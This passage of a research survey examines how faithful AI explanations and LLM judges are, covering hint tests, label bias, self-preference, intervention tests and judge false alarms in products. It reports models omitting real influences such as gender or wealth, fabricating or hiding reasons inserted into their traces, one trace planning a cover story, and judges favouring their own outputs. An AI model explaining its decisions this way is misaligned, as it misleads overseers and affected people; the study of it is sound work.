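| The model supposedly gave this answer before (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| The question's metadata contains an answer | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| The prompt offers improperly obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
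| The grading code contains an answer | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

The table leaves out the pattern search alone because its published rates by hint average about 82%, which conflicts with its overall rate of 74.4%.

For sycophancy hints, the kappa of 0.06 mostly reflects a difference in strictness rather than near-random agreement. Of the traces that only one classifier labeled faithful, the panel passed 883 and Sonnet passed 2. Given how often each classifier labeled traces faithful, kappa couldn't have been higher than about 0.064, so the observed value is close to the maximum.

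Grader hints show the opposite pattern. The two classifiers' rates are only 2.9 points apart, but they often disagree on individual traces. At least one classifier called 861 traces unfaithful, while both called only 318 unfaithful. Young's conclusion that the choice of classifier barely matters here is true of the rate, but anyone using the verdicts to choose which traces to investigate would get quite different lists from the two classifiers.

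Metadata hints are the exception in the table, because Sonnet was the more generous classifier. In one example, a model writes that answer D fits "the expected format". No pattern matches this phrase, but Sonnet treats it as an indirect reference to the metadata. This may be too generous, since the phrase could mean many things. Young had no human labels to check the three classifiers against, and all three used only the text.

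### Comparing published faithfulness figures

Young's two main classifiers scored DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness at 94.8% and 74.8%. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues reported 39% for the same model, using the same five kinds of hint and a sixth based on visual patterns. Their classifier was also based on a Claude Sonnet model, so using judges from the same family isn't enough to make two studies' figures comparable. The prompts and the version of DeepSeek-R1 differed too, and nobody has measured how much each difference contributed to the gap.

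Changing the judge also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the search and panel (98.9%) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last in both. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90.

Some of the reordering could come from the mix of hints. Each model's rate covers only the cases in which a hint changed its answer, so the rate would fall more under Sonnet for a model whose answers changed mostly because of sycophancy hints than for one whose answers changed mostly because of grader hints. Comparing models separately for each kind of hint would help show how much of the reordering comes from this mix.

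A claim that one model is 10 points more faithful than another therefore means little unless the same classifier, with the same prompt, scored both. Young recommends publishing the full prompt, running at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This is cheap, as Sonnet cost $48.99 for the whole dataset. But the range of 69.7% to 82.6% covers only three classifiers, and a fourth could easily fall outside it.

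### Changing only the label

Young changed the judge, whereas Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, kept the judge and the texts fixed and changed the labels beside the texts. Five small open-weight judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge had little reason to prefer either summary.

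The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- **Blind:** no labels.
- **Truth:** the first summary carries the label of a language model and the second that of a traditional program that extracts sentences. (In the paraphrase tests the second label is false, despite the condition's name.)
- **Flip:** the two labels swap places.
- **Placebo:** the labels are badges that sound credible but carry no information.
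- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the swapped labels, then sees the original ones and decides again.

Tapwal and colleagues measure shifted verdicts in two ways. The first is the increase in how often the judge picks the summary that the label favours. When asked for a direct verdict, Mistral-7B picked the first summary in 55% of pairs without labels and in 100% with them, a shift of 45 points. The second is the share of all movement that goes towards the favoured summary, which is 100% for Mistral-7B. The shift in points is more useful, because the share can be large even when there is hardly any movement.

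To measure shifted justifications, they compare the explanations in pairs where the verdict stayed the same. They convert each explanation to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculate how far it is from the explanation written without labels, and whether it is closer to a description of the favoured label than to a description of the other.

### Criteria first or evidence first

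Tapwal and colleagues tried three prompts for comparing summaries. In the direct prompt, they asked the judge which summary was better and why. In the criterion-by-criterion prompt, they told it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the evidence-first prompt, they had it write notes on each criterion and quote the supporting passages. They then locked the notes, and the judge scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes.

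The table gives the range across the five judges. "With labels" means the Truth condition. The last two rows come from a test in which the researchers padded one summary with redundant text.

| | Direct | Criterion by criterion | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties without labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Ties with labels | 0% | 8–22% | 83–93% |
| Shift towards the favoured summary | 29–51 points | 55–71 points | 0–1 point |
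| Verdicts changed in Reveal-After | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Explanations that echo the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

The judges were more sensitive to labels when they reasoned by criteria than when they were simply asked for a verdict. Without labels, reasoning by criteria helped them recognise most of the ties, but with labels they missed most of those ties. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria give a judge more material for justifying a preference it already has. For example, a judge can describe a padded summary as more complete.

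The printed criterion prompt may partly explain the results. The paper describes notes and scores before the verdict, but the prompt's output format has room only for a verdict followed by two to four sentences of explanation. A judge that follows this format gives its preference before its reasons, as in Chiang and Lee's rate-then-explain condition. The results are therefore better evidence against listing criteria in a prompt than against having the judge reason through them in writing.

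A different weakness of the evidence-first results is that Tapwal and colleagues don't show how often the judge finds the better summary when there is one. The judge answered "tie" for more than four pairs in five. That was usually the right answer here, but a judge that always answered "tie" would also be unaffected by labels. Before relying on the method, a bank would need to know how well the judge can tell an accurate letter from a false one, because a judge that can't do this is useless even if labels don't affect it.

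Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The paper describes the same preferences under swapped labels as following the label in one place and resisting it in another. When the two summaries were identical but labeled differently, the judges called about 98% of pairs ties. Labels may therefore matter mainly when the texts differ, but the paper doesn't specify which of the three prompts the judges received in that test.

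### The judge's own explanation

A judge that writes reasons for its score is a model explaining its output, so its reasons can be unfaithful too. In the padding test, up to 70% of explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail, though the padding added no information. A reader who saw only the explanation would think the judge had found a better summary.

Labels also affected some explanations without changing the verdict. The wording leaned towards the label in about 43% of such cases for Mistral-7B, 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 10% or less for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the explanations moved by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems too high. By their formula, 0.5 means two texts are unrelated, so 0.75 would make a judge's two explanations of the same verdict close to opposites. The distances in the padding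 test, 0.08 to 0.28, are more believable.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) tests omissions more directly. Judges compared two responses labelled with a date or author, and the researchers then swapped the labels. The judges consistently favoured responses marked as new (2025) over those marked as old (1950). They also preferred human authors to language models, and language models to unknown sources. The judges' explanations didn't mention the labels.

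The study reports the verdict shift rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate, which is the share of explanations that refer to a label. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same rates and suggests that an ideal judge would have a low shift rate and, where relevant, a moderate or high acknowledgment rate. But a judge that ignores the labels need not mention them, so acknowledgment is informative mainly for the verdicts that shifted. Young's distinction also applies here, since a judge that writes "one response is marked as human, but I considered only the content" has acknowledged the label while denying its influence.

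So for the loan letters, a judge's statement that it relied on the engineers' log doesn't prove that it did. If the judge quotes a log entry, someone can check that the entry exists and supports the label. To test whether the entry affected the label, the bank can edit a copy of the log to show that changing the postcode leaves the decision unchanged, then rerun the judge. If the judge still marks the postcode sentence as refuted, it wasn't using that entry.

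### One rule alone or among 57

A judge can also apply a criterion differently depending on the other criteria in the prompt. In a November 2026 paper from Princeton, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues had six judges decide whether AI responses broke any of 57 rules. The rules are simplified versions of those in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. For each of 500 responses, a judge assessed every rule in a separate call, then all 57 together.

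In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the response gives doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged the response for breaking the rule against regulated advice when that was the only rule in the prompt, but flagged no violations when the prompt included all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings. For almost all of these rules, judges found fewer violations when they saw the full set. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as being warm or concise, but judges also became more lenient on rules that OpenAI ranks as most important, including one about preventing imminent harm.

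Liao and colleagues also count how often the overall verdict conflicts with the separate ones. A judge that finds a violation when checking one rule alone should also find one when checking the whole set. Judges were inconsistent in this way on roughly 10% to 30% of responses with two rules and on 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of that rise is probably arithmetic, because false alarms add up across rules as they do across sentences. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of rules, with independent errors, it would flag 44% of the responses that break none of the 57. The conflict would then arise because the separate calls are too harsh, not because the joint call is too lenient. Errors don't accumulate in the rule-by-rule comparison, so the shift towards leniency is real. But that comparison doesn't show which verdict is right, because the study has no correct answers to check against. A judge asked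 only whether medical advice is "creative" may well be too harsh.

The researchers tested several remedies:

- **Prompting:** making the judge record a verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Ranking the rules:** restoring OpenAI's order of priority also helped three judges and hurt two.
- **Training:** reinforcement learning that rewarded Gemma-4-31B for matching its own separate verdicts cut inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% on new responses. It changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts but only 3.7% of the verdicts on single rules.
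- **Revising the rules:** Gemma-4-31B alternated between two roles, rewriting ambiguous rules and searching for cases that remained unclear. The two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of responses consistent and 4.0% inconsistent. Both had added explicit priorities and exemptions.

Training moved the overall verdicts towards the separate ones because the researchers chose that direction. They point out that the opposite choice would have been equally valid, so the trained judge is more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

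None of the rules concerned the faithfulness of explanations, and most faithfulness rubrics have a handful of criteria, not 57. Still, even two rules produced some inconsistency. If a bank scores omissions and false claims in one prompt this year and in two prompts next year, its letters could appear to get worse without changing. Explicit priorities, such as the repaired loan rubric's rule that only the log counts, seem worth including in any case.

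### Favouring a relative

Judges also differ in which authors they favour. Liu and colleagues raised this concern when they introduced G-Eval. They had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, which people had already compared. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even where people had preferred the freelancers'.

G-Eval offers two explanations for why GPT-4 scored GPT-written summaries above human-written ones. The pairs were hard to judge, as the human raters barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). Or GPT-4 may, when scoring, share the idea of a good summary that GPT models use when writing. The gaps were small, with all averages between 3.75 and 4, and the experiment can't separate favouritism from a preference for some quality that the human raters valued less.

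Spiliopoulou and colleagues developed a statistical method for separating favouritism from real differences in quality. A judge may score its own answers highly because they are good, or score everyone's answers highly because it is lenient. They therefore compare the judge's score for each answer with the average human score for the same answer, using a regression. In simplified form, for one judge and one quality,

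judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × own + *f* × family + error

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a related model wrote it. The constant *a* measures leniency, and *b* measures how closely the judge follows the human scores. The self-bias, *g*, is how much higher the judge scores its own answers than equally good ones by unrelated models. In the paper's illustration, *a* is 0, *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40.

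Nine models answered the same questions and then judged all the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small but large enough to matter when two models have similar scores. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is comparable to the self-bias.

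Mistral Large favoured its own answers more when scoring faithfulness to the source than when scoring other qualities. Llama 3 8B scored the faithfulness of its own answers especially harshly, although people saw little difference between the models.

These faithfulness estimates are less reliable than the others because they rely on human scores with very low agreement. If a judge's own answers are better and noisy human scores capture only part of the difference, the regression counts the rest as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they found similar overall results when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from other model families. Because they used 90% intervals, about one unbiased judge in ten would appear biased by chance.

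Tasks that a computer can check don't need human scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 judges decide whether outputs met requirements such as containing no commas or passing a particular programming test. They then counted how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met. On the programming tasks, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often with its own code as with code by unrelated models. On the writing instructions, all but one of the judges made it more often with their own outputs, but the difference was significant for only two.

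GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct. The ratio may also reflect repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism, since a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it in the same way when judging the program. The effect would be equally harmful for explanations, because a judge that shares the explained model's blind spots will tend to overlook the same errors.

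Precise criteria and hidden names don't seem to stop judges from favoring their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Without a rubric, seven of the eight judges still did this. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, though the researchers had expected an increase. Using several judges helps more. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference on the writing instructions but didn't eliminate it. A bank whose letters come from a GPT model should therefore include judges from other families, and removing the model's name from the letters won't be enough.

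## Testing explanations against what the explained model does

The judges in the previous section worked from text. Another way to check an explanation is to rerun the explained model on a changed input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified for a nursing job, repeating the question 100 times. The model chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. If the explanations were accurate, the model should still have preferred the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

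### Comparing what mattered with what the explanation cites

Matton and colleagues turn this kind of check into a score:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages. It then writes edited versions of the question that each remove or replace one concept.
2. The explained model answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
3. Each concept gets a causal effect, which measures how much editing it shifts the answers.
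4. Each concept also gets an explanation-implied effect, which is the share of explanations that present it as an influence. GPT-4o reads the explanations and decides.
5. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation between the two effects across the question's concepts.

If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* before an edit and *p*′(*y*) the probability after it, the causal effect of the edit is

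Σ *p*′(*y*) × ln(*p*′(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

This is 0 if the edit changes nothing. A concept with several edits gets their average. Because a question has few concepts and 50 answers are noisy, the researchers also use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% intervals.

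| Explained model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but the method also shows which influential concepts an explanation omits. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale, the low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined". Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the information about wealth was removed, it frequently picked the man asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model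 decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations leave this out.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, while GPT-4o scored −0.34. But GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help when the question described him as rich, and its explanations almost never mentioned wealth. A model can therefore score higher than another even when its explanations leave out something more worrying.

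Scores for single questions are also unreliable. The published effects for GPT-4o give a plain correlation of −0.50, and pooling probably moved the reported score towards the average for all the questions. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so its score of 0.45 is weak evidence about its explanations of this question.

### The same test at two banks

Suppose the two banks' models are language models whose decisions vary between runs, and each denies the original application 90% of the time. Their letters always cite income and credit history and say that the postcode played no part. The engineers edit four entries, one at a time:

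| Entry edited | Cited in the letter | Denials at Bank A | Effect at Bank A | Denials at Bank B | Effect at Bank B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 20% | 1.36 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Credit history | 1 | 30% | 1.03 | 30% | 1.03 |
| Postcode | 0 | 90% | 0 | 20% | 1.36 |
| Loan purpose | 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | | **0.98** | | **0.46** |

For income, the effect is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. The letters are identical, so a judge that reads only them can't tell the banks apart, but this test can.

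The score has its own weaknesses. Deleting the false sentence about the postcode doesn't change Bank B's score of 0.46, because the method scores a false denial the same as an omission. The repaired rubric for the loan letter scores the false denial lower. Bank B's score also rises to 0.68 if the engineers test four more entries that have no effect and that the letter doesn't mention, so two banks' scores are comparable only if the engineers test the same entries at both.

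A letter that cited all four entries would get no score, because calculating the correlation would mean dividing by zero. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a simpler rule for single cases, which is that an explanation should mention a factor if and only if that factor influences the decision. This penalises both hiding a factor and citing everything.

### Using an explanation to predict behaviour

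A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the explained model will do on new inputs. Researchers call this property simulatability, and the observer can be a language model.

Kim and colleagues built their test on Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They trained three game-playing policies with different rewards: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one loses points for attacking monsters. Each of the 41 scenarios combines a policy, a game state and a question such as "Why does the model collect wood?" An evaluator, Qwen3-32B, reads an explanation and writes five predictions, each giving a change to the game state and the action the policy should then take if the explanation is right. A program makes each change and runs the policy. The score is the share of predictions that are correct, so the evaluator never grades the explanation itself.

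Kim and colleagues compared several ways of writing explanations. Their method lists the claims in a draft, tests the doubtful ones by running the policy up to three times per claim, and removes those that fail. A control version asks the model to reflect on its draft without running tests. They also had the evaluator score each explanation with G-Eval-style rubrics.

| How the explanation was written | Predictions that came true | Informativeness | Fluency |
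|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| With tools and reflection | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| With tools and claim testing | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Kim and colleagues scored three versions of the same drafts together. Asking the model to reconsider its explanation (reflection) barely changed the faithfulness score (−0.002), while giving it test results (claim testing) raised the score by 0.22 over reflection, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.28.

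The 0.46 is useful only for comparison with the other methods. In that second scoring run, the tested explanations got 0.40, and a smaller evaluator, Qwen3-8B, gave them 0.28. The evaluator also takes its predictions from the explanation, so simple claims can lead to easier tests. The result of an edit is especially easy to predict when the explanation already reports it. In a separate test on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions copied from the explanation, but they don't describe doing so for Crafter. Claim testing's advantage may therefore come partly from repeating known results.

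A predictor may also get the answer right without using the explanation. The tabular test covered diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, where guessing scores 0.5. Explanations from a language model that had never queried the classifiers scored 0.74, the highest of any method. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important feature. The language model's score fell to 0.60 according to their tables, or 0.68 according to their text, while claim testing stayed at about 0.70. The drop came mainly from the reoffending data, where the removed feature was the number of prior crimes. General knowledge about reoffending had probably made the language model's explanations look more faithful than they were.

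One remedy is to measure how much better the predictor does with the explanation than without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this approach and finds that models' explanations of their own answers improved predictions for every model it tested. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) finds that rewriting explanations more fluently doesn't necessarily help the predictor.

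For the loan letters, a predictor without the letter would probably guess that a higher income helps and that the postcode doesn't matter. It would be right about the postcode at Bank A and wrong at Bank B. The letter matches both guesses, so it wouldn't improve the predictions at either bank, although every testable claim in it is true at Bank A. A gain of zero can therefore mean that an explanation is false or that it is true but unsurprising.

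### Reasons inserted into a reasoning trace

Researchers usually have to estimate what caused a model's answer, but Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) supplied the cause themselves in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three open-weight models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", where Einstein appeared in over 99% of answers. They then added a reason for omitting Einstein to the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. They used an extreme reason, hatred of humans, and a plausible one, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

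They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein. A judge sorted each reply into one of three categories:

- **Disclosure:** the reply gives the inserted reason as the model's own reason.
- **Fabrication:** the reply gives a different, specific reason that conflicts with the inserted one and with the model's usual answers.
- **Evasion:** the reply gives no clear reason.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
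|---|---|---|---|
| Expected item still listed, extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Expected item still listed, plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly changed the answers, but the models' explanations seldom mentioned the extreme reason. Typical replies instead cited a focus on a diversity of fields. The main results count fabrication and evasion together, so they don't show how often the models invented a reason.

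Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they also report asking it for all 30,000 answers with an inserted reason. If they asked it every time, many of DeepSeek-R1's replies responded to a false premise, because Einstein was still on the list. Among answers that did omit the item, its disclosure rate could then be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but no higher than 7% for extreme ones.

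Another possible explanation for low disclosure is that models treated the inserted reason as confidential, since the sample conversations begin with an instruction that the model's reasoning is private. In one of them, the model recalls the real reason in its trace and plans a cover story before replying, but the judge receives only the reply.

The judge's task was fairly easy because its prompt included the inserted reason. On a random sample of 500 replies, the judge matched the majority verdict of three people 93.6% of the time. It labeled about 24% of all replies as disclosures, so a judge that never reported disclosure could have matched people only about 76% of the time.

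### Does a faithful trace have to name the hint?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that planted-hint tests wrongly count incomplete traces as unfaithful. It first repeats the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models, where about 80% or more of the traces fail to report the hint. It then applies other tests to those traces.

One test replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis and checks whether the answer changes. A change shows that the trace helped produce the answer. For a small Llama model, 58 of 95 failed traces passed this test in one setting. But results varied greatly, and for Gemma 3 4B on another set of questions, none of 239 traces passed with either of two kinds of hint. A second test trains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

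The study also divides the hint's influence into two parts. Let *x* be the question and *c* the trace written without the hint, let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the versions with it, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Then

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The indirect effect measures how much the trace shifts the answer when the hint is absent. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the traces didn't mention it, but this effect still differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The traces therefore influenced the answers.

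But a trace can affect an answer and still mislead a reader about what caused that answer. Suppose the postcode leads Bank B's model to write that income is too low, and that sentence then leads to the denial. The sentence has an indirect effect, but the applicant still doesn't learn about the postcode. The study establishes that the rest of a trace can still be relevant when it omits a hint, but not that such a trace adequately explains the decision.

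The study's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. This chance rose steadily with more samples, which the study takes as a sign of incompleteness rather than occasional honesty. But a model that mentions the hint at random in 13% of its traces would also reach about 90% in 16 tries, and a user normally gets only one trace. With the other two kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference for the small models.

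These results all depend on a judge, gpt-oss-20b, that decides whether a trace acknowledges the hint's influence. It agreed with human labels on 80 of 100 traces, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that 16 traces acknowledged the hint and that the judge found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 others. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed with the human labels on 84 traces. GPT-4o agreed on 87, but its published error rates imply that it found only 4 of the 16.

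The overall rate is still close because the judge's errors nearly cancel. It flagged 14 traces when the right number was 16. The researchers also repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests on only the traces that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed. The judge's weakness therefore matters less for the study's conclusions than for verdicts on individual traces.

### Do rubric scores track these tests?

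Direct comparisons are hard to find. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues' study of compressed models found little relationship between a judge's trust ratings and a hint test, but it covered too few models to be conclusive. Kim and colleagues' judge gave the same informativeness score, 0.90, to explanations whose predictions came true 17% of the time and to explanations whose predictions came true 46% of the time. The judge was told to rate how well an explanation would equip a reader to make predictions, but to ignore whether those predictions would be right. This result is a reason not to use informativeness as a substitute for faithfulness, but it doesn't show that a faithfulness rubric would fail too.

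*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It covers explanations of denied requests under seven sets of access and benefit rules. In one case, a family applies for public housing with assets over $100,000 and a home it could live in. Either fact bars admission. A model's explanation correctly cites the assets but omits the home, so a family that reduces its assets and reapplies is denied again. A program can check exactly whether changing the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision.

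Three judges rated 2,800 such explanations from 1 to 5 on three questions. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that passed the exact check from those that failed, measured by AUROC (0.5 is chance).

| Judge | Are the reasons correct? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

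The values in the first column are low partly because a correct reason may not be enough to reverse a decision. But the correctness ratings also barely tracked an exact check of whether the explanation gave a true reason (0.54 to 0.56). The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness.

The second column shows that a strong judge can predict a behavioural result when asked to. The quality ratings may have benefited from coming straight after the prediction question. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate call, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations.

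This success may not carry over to judging whether an explanation is faithful to a neural network. Written rules decide these cases, so a capable judge can work out what would happen if the family reduced its assets. But nobody has written down the rules that Bank B's model follows, so a judge would have to guess what the model would do if the postcode changed.

### Giving the judge the results

If a judge's prompt includes the results of tests on the explained model, the judge doesn't have to guess whether the explanation is faithful. The loan rubric supplies these results through the engineers' log, while Kim and colleagues' system runs the policy and labels each claim from the results. The language model can then find the claims, match them to tests and check whether the two agree, all of which it can do by reading.

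The main drawback is extra computation. Kim and colleagues' claim testing used about 38,700 tokens per question, against 14,900 for the same system without it. Matton and colleagues limited each of their tests to 30 questions because of cost. If a bank's model varies between runs, testing ten entries with one edit each takes 550 runs per applicant, with 50 runs for the original and 50 for each edited version. A conventional credit model that always gives the same answer to the same input needs only 11 runs.

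Testing also requires access to the model. A regulator who has only the letters can't rerun the bank's model, and neither can an applicant. Kim and colleagues note that without a tool that queries the model directly, their system can only mark claims as unverified.

### What intervention tests can miss

As with the loan log, changing one factor at a time can wrongly reject a true claim when any one of several factors is enough for the decision, as in the housing case. Kim and colleagues' system has this weakness because it rejects a claim if removing the supposedly critical feature doesn't change the action.

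The problem could be common in rule-based decisions. In six of Arunkumar's seven rule systems, at least 95% of denials with several separate reasons could not be reversed by correcting just one of them. These figures count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. Engineers can test combinations of changes instead, but ten entries give 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all.

The edits can introduce errors. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) notes that answer options in the social bias questions sometimes describe people by their identity. Editing a concept then changes the options too, which can make the same choice look like a different answer. The study replaces these descriptions with neutral labels such as "Person 1". *LIBERTy* (2026) finds that edits written by language models resemble those written by people, but fail when compared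 with examples generated from a known causal process, because they reflect assumptions about what should change. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of this kind don't suit language models, partly because the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs. This variation makes a single rerun unreliable, but repeated sampling largely solves the problem. Matton and colleagues collect 50 answers per version for this reason, though this takes more computation.

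Some false explanations would pass any test that only edits the input. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers using the schoolbook method. Changing the numbers would not show that this explanation was false, as long as the method it really used also gave the right sum.

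## What happens when judge scores are used in products and in training

Most of the benchmarks described so far contain many faulty items. In a working product, faults can be rare, so most of a judge's flags may be false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools help teachers plan lessons and give students feedback on their writing.

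MagicSchool runs 21 language-model judges, which it calls evaluators. Each checks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise, a truncated response or an ungrounded claim, and returns a pass or a fail with a reason. The judges send flags to analysts without blocking anything, and the analysts decide whether the product needs changing.

Over six months, the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported about 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined every reported failure and did not confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Analysts spent time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

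### Why rare faults make false alarms costly

Suppose a bank sends 100,000 letters and 1 in 1,000 contains a false claim. A judge with access to the engineers' logs catches 90% of the 100 false letters and wrongly flags 1% of the accurate ones. It flags 90 false letters and 999 accurate ones. An analyst who reads all 1,089 will find a false claim in about one in twelve.

In general, if a share *π* of items is faulty, the judge catches a share *t* of the faulty items, and its false-positive rate is *f*, then

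precision = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The table gives the precision of a judge that catches 90% of faults.

| Faulty letters | False-positive rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Catching all 100 false letters would raise the judge's precision only from 8% to 9%. For half of its flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Such a low rate is hard to confirm, because a judge that wrongly flags none of 300 sound letters could still have a false-positive rate of about 1%.

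### What MagicSchool changed

The team built two synthetic test sets. The first pairs 2,482 difficult requests with ordinary responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, to measure how often the judges flag normal output. The second has 570 responses that the team wrote or generated to contain a severe failure.

The team then changed most of the judges to assess a response up to five times and flag it only if every run fails it. They also chose the judge model separately for each evaluator. Finally, they softened many of the rubrics so that a response fails only if the fault is unambiguous, dominates the response, or shows in the response as a whole rather than in one checklist item.

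| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the benchmark | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that an audit confirmed | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73–100% | 100% |

These results fit the arithmetic above. Twenty-one judges each assessed 2,482 responses, giving about 52,000 verdicts. The false-positive rate therefore fell from about 7.6% to 0.09%, but even at the lower rate, half of the flags were wrong.

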